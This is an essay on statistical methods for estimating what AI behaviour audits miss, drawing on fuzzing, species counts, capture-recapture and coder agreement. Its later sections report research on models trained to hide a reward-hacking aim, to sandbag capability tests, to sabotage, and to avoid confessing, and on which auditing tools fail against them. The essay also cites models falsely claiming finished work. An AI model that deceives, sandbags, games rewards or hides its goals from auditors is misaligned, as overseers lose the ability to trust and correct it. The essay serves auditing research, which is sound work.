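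In his main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image library called libjpeg-turbo for a week. AFL normally displays the time since it last found a new path, which is the length of its current quiet run. This was 18 minutes after 12 hours of testing and 31 seconds after 24 hours. AFL found nearly 5,000 paths in the first 12 hours and only about 150 in the next 12, but a tester who relied on the display would have thought the search was going better at 24 hours than at 12.

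The singletons gave a more sensible estimate. After 12 hours there were 447 singletons in 63.6 million inputs, for a missing mass of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours there were 95 in 124.8 million, or a little under 1 in a million. Böhme argues that this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a security flaw, provided that testing has found none so far and the testing tool would detect one. An input that revealed a flaw would also reveal a new species, so finding a flaw can't be more likely than finding a new species. The same reasoning applies to an unlisted severe behaviour in an AI model, if coders would recognise it.

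The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. Böhme's figures imply an estimated total of about 6,370 at 12 hours and 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. So the 24-hour estimate was too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high, even though Chao1 is meant to be a lower bound.

Böhme then ran ten 100-hour searches on each of six programs. The estimated total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. This is limited evidence that the estimates were accurate, because the final value was the same method's estimate at 100 hours. The measured error had to reach zero by then even if the method was wrong.

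One of the two slower programs, libxml2, gives a better test because Böhme kept it running. At 48 hours the average search had found 6,672 paths, an estimated 67% of the paths, which implies a total of about 9,900. By 800 hours it had found 10,846, more than the estimated total. He attributes such underestimates to large numbers of rare paths with unequal probabilities, as in the second model in the table above.

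### The share of users who meet an undiscovered defect

Böhme's probabilities apply to a fuzzer's inputs, and a path that AFL hits once in a million inputs might be one that customers use every day. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas use the same estimate, f1/n, for users. If each observation is a user encountering a defect during a trial release, f1/n is the share of observations whose defect occurred only once, and it estimates the chance that the next user will encounter a defect nobody has found.

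They call this a conservative upper bound and write that it never understates the risk. Their own test shows that this is true only on average. They simulated a product with 20 equally common bugs and compared f1/n with the true missing mass:

| Observations | Average estimate | Average true value | Runs in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
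| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 observations, the estimate was too low in 47% of runs, so a developer who used it as an upper limit would have been wrong almost half the time. The estimate's built-in caution is at most 1/n, far smaller than the effect of chance in a sample of this size. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error, such as the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues quote, and a developer who wants an upper limit needs to include it.

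They also explain that bug archives are no use for this calculation, because people usually report a defect only once, however many users have met it, so nearly every defect in an archive looks like a singleton. Auditors would have the same difficulty with a collection of published AI incidents or a deduplicated library of successful attacks. They need a record of every encounter, even if it is the hundredth time the model has falsely claimed to have finished its work.

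If a program crashes when users open a menu, nobody can encounter the bugs inside the menu. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that these hidden bugs add nothing to the estimate, because no more users can reach them than reach the crash. This is right until the developer repairs the menu. All those users can then reach the bugs behind the crash, and if the crash was common, it was never part of the missing mass. Similarly, an AI agent that always fails to log in has a very short list of behaviours, so auditors should count again with new transcripts after the login is repaired.

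### Counting the theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used these methods in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* to count what a language model could produce. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, treated names that led to the same page as one theorem, and counted how often each theorem came up.

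GPT-3.5 named 868 different theorems and GPT-4o named 702. When the researchers added their estimates of the theorems not yet named, the order reversed, with totals of 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a larger share of rarely named theorems. An auditor comparing two behaviour inventories could see the same reversal, since the model with the shorter list may have more behaviours left to find.

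To check the method, they hid between half and three quarters of the answers and predicted how many theorems would appear only in the hidden part. The predictions were close. But the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible one, while the published totals are forecasts for 100 times as many answers as the models gave. The two invented models described earlier differ little over a short forecast but enormously over a long one, so close predictions at three times the visible sample are weak evidence that the forecasts at 100 times are accurate.

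The researchers chose 100 because their estimates level off at around 80 times the sample, but the formula would make them level off whether or not the model had run out of theorems. It uses only the numbers of theorems that came up once, twice and so on up to a cut-off of 6, 8 or 10 times, and multiplies each number by a weight. As the forecast gets longer, every weight approaches a fixed value, so the estimate stops growing. In a similar exercise with human diseases, one model had named 763 and the formula estimated its total at 763, which, taken literally, means that another 15 million answers from that model would contain no new diseases.

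In 2017, Viet-Thi Tran and colleagues used models from ecology to predict how many new themes would appear in the answers to a survey's open-ended questions if the survey continued. Such a forecast is closer to what auditors need than an estimate of the total number of categories, because they can test it. For example, if the forecast is that another 400 transcripts should add about eight categories, they can read those transcripts and count the new categories.

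### Categories that change during the count

All these formulas assume that the categories stay the same while the auditors count. The Good–Turing derivation adds up the probabilities of a fixed set of behaviours, so it is meaningless if the set depends on who is coding or how much they have coded so far.

Chao1 is more sensitive than Good–Turing to changes in the categories because it squares the number of singletons. Merging 6 of the audit's 12 singletons into 3 pairs halves the estimated missing mass, but it cuts the estimated number of missing categories from 12 to 2, so the list of 37 categories looks 95% complete by count. Dividing flattery by topic, user and strength has the opposite effect. With 23 singletons and 9 doubletons, the estimate rises to 29 missing categories, and the longer list looks only 65% complete.

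The theorem study has a real example of this. GPT-4o had named 59% of its estimated total when only results with "theorem" in their names counted. The same answers gave a figure of 40% when lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items counted too.

Auditors can avoid most of this problem by freezing the codebook before they count, as the earlier rules for merging and splitting require. They also need to recode the earlier transcripts after adding a category. AutoTraceGT doesn't recode them, so its apparent singletons may not be singletons. A single wrong label can also create or remove a singleton.

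### Transcripts that aren't independent

The formulas also assume that each transcript is an independent draw from the same population. Suppose 400 transcripts come from 40 users with ten conversations each, and one user has an unusual setup that makes the agent send duplicate emails. The behaviour may appear in all ten of that user's conversations, so it isn't a singleton, even though only one of the 40 users encountered it. Users outside the sample may have equally odd setups, and f1/n won't reflect the behaviours those setups cause.

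The simplest solution is to draw one conversation per user. If auditors need several per user, they can count users instead of transcripts, so that a singleton is a behaviour seen with only one user. They should do the same for agent tasks that share a code repository or a set of tools. The theorem study has a milder version of the problem. The 20 theorems in one answer aren't independent draws, because a model that has just listed Pythagoras's theorem is unlikely to list it again.

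The population has to stay the same as well, so an estimate becomes outdated along with the logs it came from.

### Searches guided by earlier finds

A guided search breaks the assumption of independence by design. AFL finds so much because it keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make further inputs. After ten minutes on libjpeg-turbo, its tests had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's formula forecast 71.7% after another five minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%. An input that happens to contain the right file header, for example, can lead to later inputs that reach a region of the program that earlier ones had almost no chance of reaching. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

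He found that the effect usually fades as AFL makes fewer discoveries and so changes its search less. Auditors shouldn't assume it will fade in their case, because a person or an AI agent looking for misbehaviour can change strategy completely after one interesting find.

Guidance can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the auditors take the 12 singletons from their 400 transcripts and search the logs for 20 conversations similar to each, as the AI agent that Husain and Shankar recommend might do. They now have 640 transcripts and several examples of every former singleton. If the search found no new behaviours, f1 is zero, and so is the estimated missing mass. But they haven't added any behaviours to the list, so an ordinary conversation is as likely as before to show an unlisted one.

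If the auditors instead move on after seeing a behaviour once, as a red team hunting for new failures might, nearly everything they find will be a singleton. The estimate will then be close to 100%, even if ordinary users would rarely meet an unlisted behaviour.

Avestimehr and colleagues make a related distinction for AI systems that generate candidates, keep the ones that pass a check and train on them. Applied to one batch of output, Good–Turing estimates how much of what the system currently tends to produce is missing from that batch, not how much of its output would be new compared with everything it has found before. They also show that such a system can get stuck on its early finds and leave others undiscovered indefinitely, even if it could have reached them at the start. In their model, pulling the system back towards a fixed starting distribution in every round prevents this. An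 automated red team that builds new attacks from its earlier successes could get stuck in the same way. Mixing in fresh starting prompts is a sensible precaution that would keep the search broad, but the red team's singletons would still not be representative of ordinary use.

The separate random sample that auditors code after freezing the codebook also solves this problem, because it no longer matters how they found the listed behaviours. The missing mass of the frozen list is the chance that a new transcript shows an unlisted behaviour, so auditors can estimate it as the percentage of transcripts in the sample that show one.

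This also gives the auditors a much tighter limit. If 12 of 400 fresh transcripts show an unlisted behaviour, the estimate is again 3%, but the 95% upper limit is just under 5%, compared with 29% from the guarantee for Good–Turing. The new limit needs no assumption about rare behaviours. It still holds if the auditors then add the new behaviours to the list, because additions can only reduce the missing mass.

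They can also estimate how much is missing after that addition by counting the behaviours that occur in exactly one of the random transcripts and that the guided search hadn't already found. Suppose the original 400 random transcripts were this separate sample, and a guided search done without looking at them had already found 7 of the 12 singletons. Only 5 would then count, and the estimated missing mass of the combined list would be 5/400, or 1.25%.

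## Comparing independent teams and planting known behaviours

Estimates based on singletons need a random sample, so a red team that follows its best leads can't use them. But if two teams search the same model separately, they can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how much both have missed. Auditors can also test a search by training a known behaviour into a model and checking whether the search finds it.

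### Estimating a total from the overlap

Biologists count animals this way and call it capture-recapture. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) uses the example of a pond. Someone catches 41 frogs, bands them and lets them go. A week later they catch 62 frogs, six of which have bands. If the 41 banded frogs are also 6/62 of all the frogs in the pond, the pond holds about 424 frogs.

In an audit, the first team's list takes the place of the bands. Suppose one team lists 30 behaviours and another lists 28, with 18 on both lists, so that the joint list has 40. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 behaviours, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the model's behaviours too, then its 28 are 60% of the total, and the total is about 47. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists and m for the overlap, this is the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

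total = n1 × n2 / m

It gives 30 × 28 / 18 = 46.7, so about seven behaviours are on neither list.

The formula tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end: (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1. The audit's estimate barely changes, to 46.3, but the pond's drops from 424 frogs to 377 because only six frogs were caught twice. Chance alone gives the audit's estimate a typical error of about four behaviours, so the true total could easily be in the low fifties even if every assumption holds.

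A simpler measure is any-two agreement, the number of items both teams found divided by the number that either found. Here it is 18/40, or 45%. For more than two teams, it is the average over all pairs. If the Lincoln-Petersen assumptions hold and the two lists are about equally long, an agreement of A means that each team found about 2A / (1 + A) of all behaviours. For 45% this is 62%, and two such teams would together find about 86%. An agreement of 45% is therefore compatible with a fairly complete joint list, but also with a very incomplete one, because the assumptions rarely hold.

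### Behaviours that are hard for everyone

Lincoln-Petersen assumes that a team is equally likely to find each behaviour. Suppose instead that a model has 60 behaviours, 30 easy to find and 30 hard. The teams work independently, and each has a 90% chance of finding any given easy behaviour and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours in the model | 30 | 30 | 60 |
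| Found by each team, on average | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Found by both teams | 24.3 | 0.3 | 24.6 |
| On the joint list | 29.7 | 5.7 | 35.4 |

The estimate is 30 × 30 / 24.6, or about 37. The teams have 35 behaviours on their joint list, so they would conclude that they had missed one or two. They have actually missed about 25, nearly all of them hard, even though their 69% agreement looks excellent.

This happens because the second team found 82% of the first team's list only because that list was mostly easy behaviours, so the overlap is almost entirely easy ones. If the two teams have the same chance of finding each behaviour, the estimate is roughly the true total divided by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of those chances across behaviours divided by their average. Here the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so c is 0.8 and the estimate is 60 / 1.64, or about 37. Under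 that assumption, differences in difficulty can only lower the estimate. Chao1 also underestimates on average, for much the same reason.

One remedy is to estimate easy and hard behaviours separately. With the average counts in the table, this gives the correct total for each group, because 27 × 27 / 24.3 and 3 × 3 / 0.3 both equal 30. But an average overlap of 0.3 means that the teams usually share no hard behaviours, and the formula then divides by zero. The chance that they share at least one is only 26%. Geer quotes a 1993 simulation study by Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta, who recommended such grouping only if every group includes some faults found by more than one reviewer. Hard behaviours are the most likely to fail that condition.

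### Teams that share blind spots

Two teams can also miss the same behaviours because they work alike. If they share findings halfway through, each will list some of the other's, so the overlap will grow and the estimate will shrink. Auditors can prevent this by keeping the teams apart until both lists are final. A shared background is harder to remove. People trained in the same company tend to look for the same faults, and teams that start from the same published list of risks tend to find what is on it.

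With AI auditors the problem can be much worse, because someone could easily run one auditing agent twice and call the runs two teams. Suppose the underlying model never flags 20 of the 60 behaviours, and each run has a 75% chance of finding each of the other 40. Each run lists 30 behaviours, they share 22 or 23, and the estimate is 40, which is the number of behaviours this agent is able to notice. More runs would make the estimate more precise without moving it closer to 60.

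Using different prompts helps, as does using models from different developers, though Lu and colleagues warned that leading models may share some blind spots. A person and an AI agent probably make a better pair than two agents. For example, when AutoTraceGT and human experts read the same transcripts, each found failures that the other missed.

Teams that work very differently bias the estimate in the opposite direction. In the shop chatbot example, the random readers found five behaviours and the attackers found 24, with four in common, so Lincoln-Petersen gives 5 × 24 / 4 = 30 behaviours, although there are only 25 and the joint list already includes them all.

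Auditors have to choose what a second team is for. To get the longest list, they should hire people who will search differently from the first team. If they want to estimate what is missing, they should instead give both teams the same brief and access, and expect the estimate to be too low.

### Deciding when two entries match

To count the overlap, someone must first decide which entries on the two lists describe the same behaviour. One team may have written "claims to have run tests that it did not run" and the other "overstates how thoroughly it checked its work". Whether these match depends on how finely behaviours are divided, and the teams may have divided them differently.

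A few matching decisions change the result a lot. Suppose the person comparing the lists of 30 and 28 behaviours overlooks three true matches. The overlap falls from 18 to 15, the estimated total rises from 47 to 56, and the number missing from the joint list rises from about 7 to 13. If they wrongly match three pairs instead, the estimated total falls to 40 and only three behaviours seem to be missing.

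People disagree about which entries match. In a 2008 study by Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 50 novices tested the usability of software and listed its problems. They then matched one another's problems, first alone and then in teams, and ten experts independently matched the same problems. The level of agreement between the novices' lists was similar whoever did the matching, about 40% on average, but individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same. Two people can therefore report the same overlap of 18 while pairing different entries, so a stable count doesn't prove that the matching is right.

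A false entry also inflates the estimate, because when one team lists something the model doesn't do, the other team is unlikely to list it. Auditors should therefore check the transcripts for every entry that only one team reported. They should also write down the rule for matching entries before anyone applies it, have two people apply it separately, and publish the estimate from each person's matches.

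### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers adopted capture-recapture to decide whether to inspect a document again. The inspectors read it separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects gives an estimate of how many remain. Stephen Eick and colleagues were the first to do this, in 1993, using design documents. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. That is weak support for the estimates, because inspectors who have all missed the same defects will find a low estimate plausible.

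Testing an estimate properly requires knowing the true total. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used eight versions of requirements documents, four for a cash machine or a parking garage and four for satellite software. Each contained 15 to 29 known defects, which its developers had originally made and the experimenters had put back. Six to eight professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspected each version, working alone. Briand and colleagues then compared the estimate from every possible group of two or more inspectors with the true number of defects.

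The table gives the median error for three methods. Like Lincoln-Petersen, the second method assumes that inspectors differ in skill but that all defects are equally hard to find.

| What the method allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | −36% | −28% |
| Differences between inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Differences between defects (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

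An error of −45% on a cash machine document with 29 defects means an estimate of 16. The first two methods also gave estimates for only 112 of the 139 possible pairs, apparently because the other 27 pairs had no defect in common.

Briand and colleagues considered a median error above 20% too large for practical use, and concluded that a team needs at least four inspectors. They recommend the jackknife for teams of four or five. In its simplest form, this method takes the number of defects on the joint list and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k inspectors found. It still tends to underestimate the total, and single estimates varied a good deal. Allowing for differences between defects improved the estimates much more than allowing for differences between inspectors. However, these inspectors were all professionals in a mature organisation, and skill might matter more in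 a team that mixes experts and beginners.

Although the errors are mostly in one direction, an auditor can't remove the bias from a two-team estimate simply by adding a fixed percentage, such as 80%. Briand and colleagues tried multiplying every estimate by a constant, using seven of the documents to correct the eighth. The median error across all documents came close to zero, but only because the remaining errors cancelled out. Documents with severe underestimates still had them, and documents with mild ones now had overestimates. With two inspectors, the correction also made the variance roughly two to four times as large, depending on the method.

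Inspectors' own guesses may be no worse than these methods. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated the share of defects they had found, with a median error of zero. They still wanted an objective method because nobody else can check a guess.

These results probably apply to audits, at least in direction. Some entries in a behaviour inventory are harder to find than others, as in a requirements document, and the difficulty probably varies more. Geer proposed in 2015 that companies commission three or more independent attacks on the same software to estimate how many security flaws remain undiscovered. Judging by the NASA data, three attacks are too few.

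### How much usability experts disagree

Usability testing is closer to reading transcripts, because an evaluator watches people use a product and lists the problems they have, with no answer key. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John), four evaluators separately analysed the same four recorded sessions and together listed 93 problems. Only 20% of these were on all four lists, and 46% were on just one. The simple jackknife would put the total at about 125, counting only problems visible in those four recordings.

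Researchers call this disagreement the evaluator effect. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of it in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among novice and experienced evaluators, for simple and complex systems, and for cosmetic and severe problems.

Rolf Molich ran a series of comparisons in which professional teams evaluated the same product however they chose. In the first, four teams tested a desktop calendar. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, counts 162 problems, only one of which was found by all four teams. Two of the teams shared only 2 of 100 problems, or 2%, and the average over all six pairs was about 4%.

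In the fourth comparison, 17 teams evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York and reported 340 different issues. Only nine issues appeared in more than half the teams' reports, and 205 appeared in just one. The teams that reported those 205 issues rated 61 of them as serious or critical. Unless many of the 61 were false alarms, which couldn't be determined from the study, a company that hired any one of these teams alone would have missed serious problems.

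Low agreement in such comparisons has two causes. The teams watched different users do different tasks, so different problems came up, and the teams also noticed different things. Sauro collected 33 measurements of any-two agreement to separate these causes. The median was 27% overall and 59% in studies where the evaluators all watched the same participants. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?*, from the same consultancy, gives 17% for studies with little control, which matches the median in Sauro's table when the controlled studies are left out. The 59% is less certain, because Sauro says it comes from nine measurements but the table marks ten as controlled, and their median is about 50%.

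Two audit teams can expect an overlap of roughly 17% if they choose their own prompts and draw their own transcripts, and 50% to 60% if they read the same transcripts. Auditors should decide which comparison they want. Two teams reading the same 400 transcripts can estimate how many behaviours they missed in those transcripts, but not how many never appeared in them. Two teams with separate samples test for both kinds of omission together, but their overlap is smaller and their estimate less reliable.

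Experts notice severe problems more often than problems in general, but a typical expert can still miss half of the severe ones or more. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recorded usability tests with five users. Nine watched sessions with a moderator and ten watched sessions without one. Each professional reported about a third of all the problems their group found. For problems that at least one person considered critical or serious, the figures were 50% and 40% respectively.

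They also disagreed about severity. Among problems that several people reported, one person rated the problem critical and another rated it minor in 24% of cases with a moderator and 30% without. So two audit teams that compare only the behaviours they rated severe may find little overlap, even where both found the same ones.

### Planting a known behaviour

The methods so far all compare one incomplete list with another. Planting gives auditors a few known answers to check their search against. They add known faults to the material, run their usual search, and count how many of those faults they find.

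In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed planting known faults in software to estimate how many others it contains. The planted faults serve the same purpose as banded frogs in a population count. Suppose auditors plant ten behaviours in a model, and a team that doesn't know about them finds six, along with 24 that were already there. If the team finds natural behaviours as readily as planted ones, it has found 60% of the natural behaviours, so there are 40 in total.

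Briand and colleagues report the standard objection to planting faults, which John Musa and others made in 1984. Faults that resemble natural ones are hard to plant, and planted faults are much easier to find. If the team's chance of finding a natural behaviour is really 30%, the 24 it found imply a total of 80, twice the estimate of 40.

Researchers plant a behaviour in an AI model through training. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way its training scored its answers, and trained it to conceal this. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. It also cites a 2025 exercise in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities,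 and auditors who could only converse with the models could not tell which ones.

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the reward-hacking model to an AI agent instead. Under realistic conditions, one agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. If the agents were independent, just four would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The larger group did no better, which suggests either that the agents made the same mistakes or that correct findings got lost in the pooling.

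### Detection rates in AuditBench

Testing a search on one hidden aim doesn't show how well it finds other behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback when people say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

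All the main models started from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method that taught it to imitate evasive replies or a tougher one that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could converse with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (very roughly 19,000 words), it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another model judged at least one of them correct. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

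| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
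| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the helper, since the same tools didn't help the agent without it. The agent often didn't use the tools, and it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

How the models were trained affected the agent's success as much as which tool it used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the tougher training. On the latter group, which was the hardest, no tool did more than 2.1 percentage points better than ordinary conversation. The best tool's 58% average includes a success rate of about 85% on models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations.

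Changing the search method is more effective than repeating the same search. On one of the easier models, which was sceptical about laws regulating AI, the agent with no extra tool succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, ten more runs would have about a 48% chance of finding the behaviour. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so a single run with that method would be more likely to find the behaviour than ten runs without it.

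Results from agents that read Petri's summaries show how shared prompts can steer a search. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that didn't, and in half of their runs they used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without the summaries. But they more often found a planted tendency to defer to users who are wrong, in 41 runs compared with 17.

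Those four numbers show how much the choice of a second team matters. Suppose half of a model's behaviours are as easy to find as the animal welfare one, and the other half are as easy to find as the deference. Two independent runs without Petri would give a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of about 76% of the true total, while one run with Petri and one without would give about 103%. These two behaviours are an unusually favourable pair, because each kind of agent was good at finding the one that the other struggled to find. Still, they suggest that giving the second team a different starting point can remove much of the bias.

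Agents sometimes misidentified a planted behaviour even after seeing the evidence. One planted behaviour makes the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery and got the answer wrong. The same mistake in an inventory would have put the behaviour under an existing category instead of giving it its own entry.

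AuditBench doesn't penalise a run for its nine wrong guesses, so the detection rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a normal model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, checked this for the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Three models are also too few to establish a high detection rate, since a method that catches such models only 37% of the time would catch all three about once in 20 attempts.

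### Why a recovery rate doesn't carry over

If an auditor's procedure recovers 58% of planted behaviours, it could find a higher or lower share of natural ones.

Planted behaviours are easier to find for several reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a habit that emerges throughout training may be more diffuse. Models trained on documents about their own behaviour can also repeat the contents of those documents. The agent also starts from the premise that there is something to find. An ordinary auditor has no such assurance and has to decide when an odd reply is worth pursuing.

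*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and measured how often each model's written reasoning mentioned its bias when the bias had decided the answer. An agent then searched for the biases by conversation alone. It succeeded more often with models that mentioned their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A natural bias that never appears in the reasoning could therefore be much harder to find than a planted one that does.

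The people planting behaviours also have to think of them first. Nobody at OpenAI would have planted Calculator Hacking before GPT-5.1 started doing it. A recovery rate measures how well a search finds behaviours that somebody could already describe, but an open-ended audit is meant to find behaviours that nobody has thought of yet.

However, the models in AuditBench were trained not to confess to their planted behaviours, and most natural behaviours on an inventory come without such training. A reader with the log can catch a model that falsely reports finished work, for example. Even after the concealment training, the auditing agent reliably found planted flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by talking to the model, because these show up in ordinary replies. The agent was also a small model with a small budget, so a stronger one with more time would presumably find more.

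Software researchers faced a similar problem with capture-recapture, which they had mostly tested on documents with a known number of defects. Walia and Carver (2008) argued in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that nobody should rely on the method in real development before testing it on natural defects, and they tested it on two requirements documents written by students. Auditors of AI models can do something comparable by taking a past version of a model whose faults came to light after release, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, and giving it to a team that doesn't know the history. Such teams are getting harder to find, and an AI auditor's training data may include accounts of the failure.

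A poor result from planting is more informative than a good one, because most of the reasons above make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. A search that misses half of the planted behaviours is unlikely to have produced a nearly complete list, but one that finds them all may still have missed natural ones. Auditors can make the result more useful by planting behaviours of different kinds, including some that appear only with a rare trigger, and reporting a detection rate for each kind instead of one average.

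Auditors can also plant transcripts instead of training a model, which is much cheaper and tests the coders directly. Suppose they add 20 transcripts that show unlisted behaviours, and the coders flag 14. That is a detection rate of about 70%, though with only 20 transcripts the true rate could be as low as about half. At 70%, ruling out a 1% rate of unlisted behaviour with 95% confidence takes 427 transcripts in which the coders flag nothing, instead of the 299 needed if they caught every case.

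## Checking that coders agree, and what agreement does not show

The estimates in the previous sections all start from labels, and the people and programs that assign labels make mistakes. To check for mistakes, auditors usually have two coders label the same transcripts separately and measure how much they agree, which researchers call inter-coder reliability. A good score is evidence that people can apply the list consistently, but very weak evidence that the list is complete.

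### Kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders read the 400 transcripts of the constructed audit and mark those in which the agent misreports what a tool returned.

| | Second coder marks it | Second coder doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 8 | 6 |
| First coder doesn't | 6 | 380 |

The coders agree on 388 of the 400 transcripts, or 97%, but nearly all of that agreement is on transcripts that neither of them marked. Each coder marked 14 transcripts, or 3.5%. If each had picked 14 at random, we would expect both to mark about 0.1% of the transcripts (0.035²) and both to leave about 93.1% blank (0.965²), so they would agree on about 93.2% by chance.

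Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.97 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56. For a rare behaviour, kappa is close to the share of either coder's marks that the other coder also made, which here is 8 of 14, or 57%.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The coders disagree on 3% of the transcripts. If all 800 of their decisions, 28 marks and 772 blanks, were put in one pile and two were drawn at random, the two would differ 6.76% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 3/6.76, which is also about 0.56.

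Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing data, and it can treat a disagreement between "mild" and "strong" as smaller than one between "mild" and "extreme". Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend it as the standard for reasons like these. They also object that kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each category, so it can be higher when two coders use a category at different rates. The effect is small in the example. If one coder had made all 12 of the lone marks, kappa would have risen from 0.556 to 0.559, and alpha would have stayed the same.

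Neither measure shows which coder is right. If the 12 transcripts that only one coder marked are all false alarms, the behaviour occurs in 8 transcripts. If the other coder overlooked it in all 12, it occurs in at least 20, and the overlap between the coders gives an estimate of about 25 (14 × 14 / 8). Someone has to reread those 12 transcripts to find out.

### Why rare behaviours score badly

Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on how accurate the coders are. Suppose two coders each mark a behaviour in 90% of the transcripts that show it and in 1% of those that don't, and that they make their mistakes independently. The table gives the expected scores as the behaviour gets rarer.

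| Transcripts that show the behaviour | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of a coder's marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 0.80 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 0.80 | 91% |
| 1 in 50 | 98% | 0.57 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 0.42 | 48% |
| 1 in 400 | 98% | 0.16 | 18% |

Raw agreement rises while kappa falls sharply, although the coders are as skilled in the last row as in the first. Statisticians call this a paradox, and it occurs in real studies. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people rated 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa (in Fleiss's version, for several raters) was 0.027. On five other items they all gave every extract the same rating, and the researchers couldn't calculate kappa because chance agreement was 100%, which makes the formula divide by zero.

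The low kappa scores in the table are a useful warning for an audit. At 1 in 400, fewer than one in five of a coder's marks are right, so a definition written from those examples would mostly describe mistakes. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports critics' complaint that kappa underestimates agreement on rare categories, such as rare diseases, because its model of chance unrealistically assumes that coders always guess. That complaint may well be justified when the coders are two good doctors.

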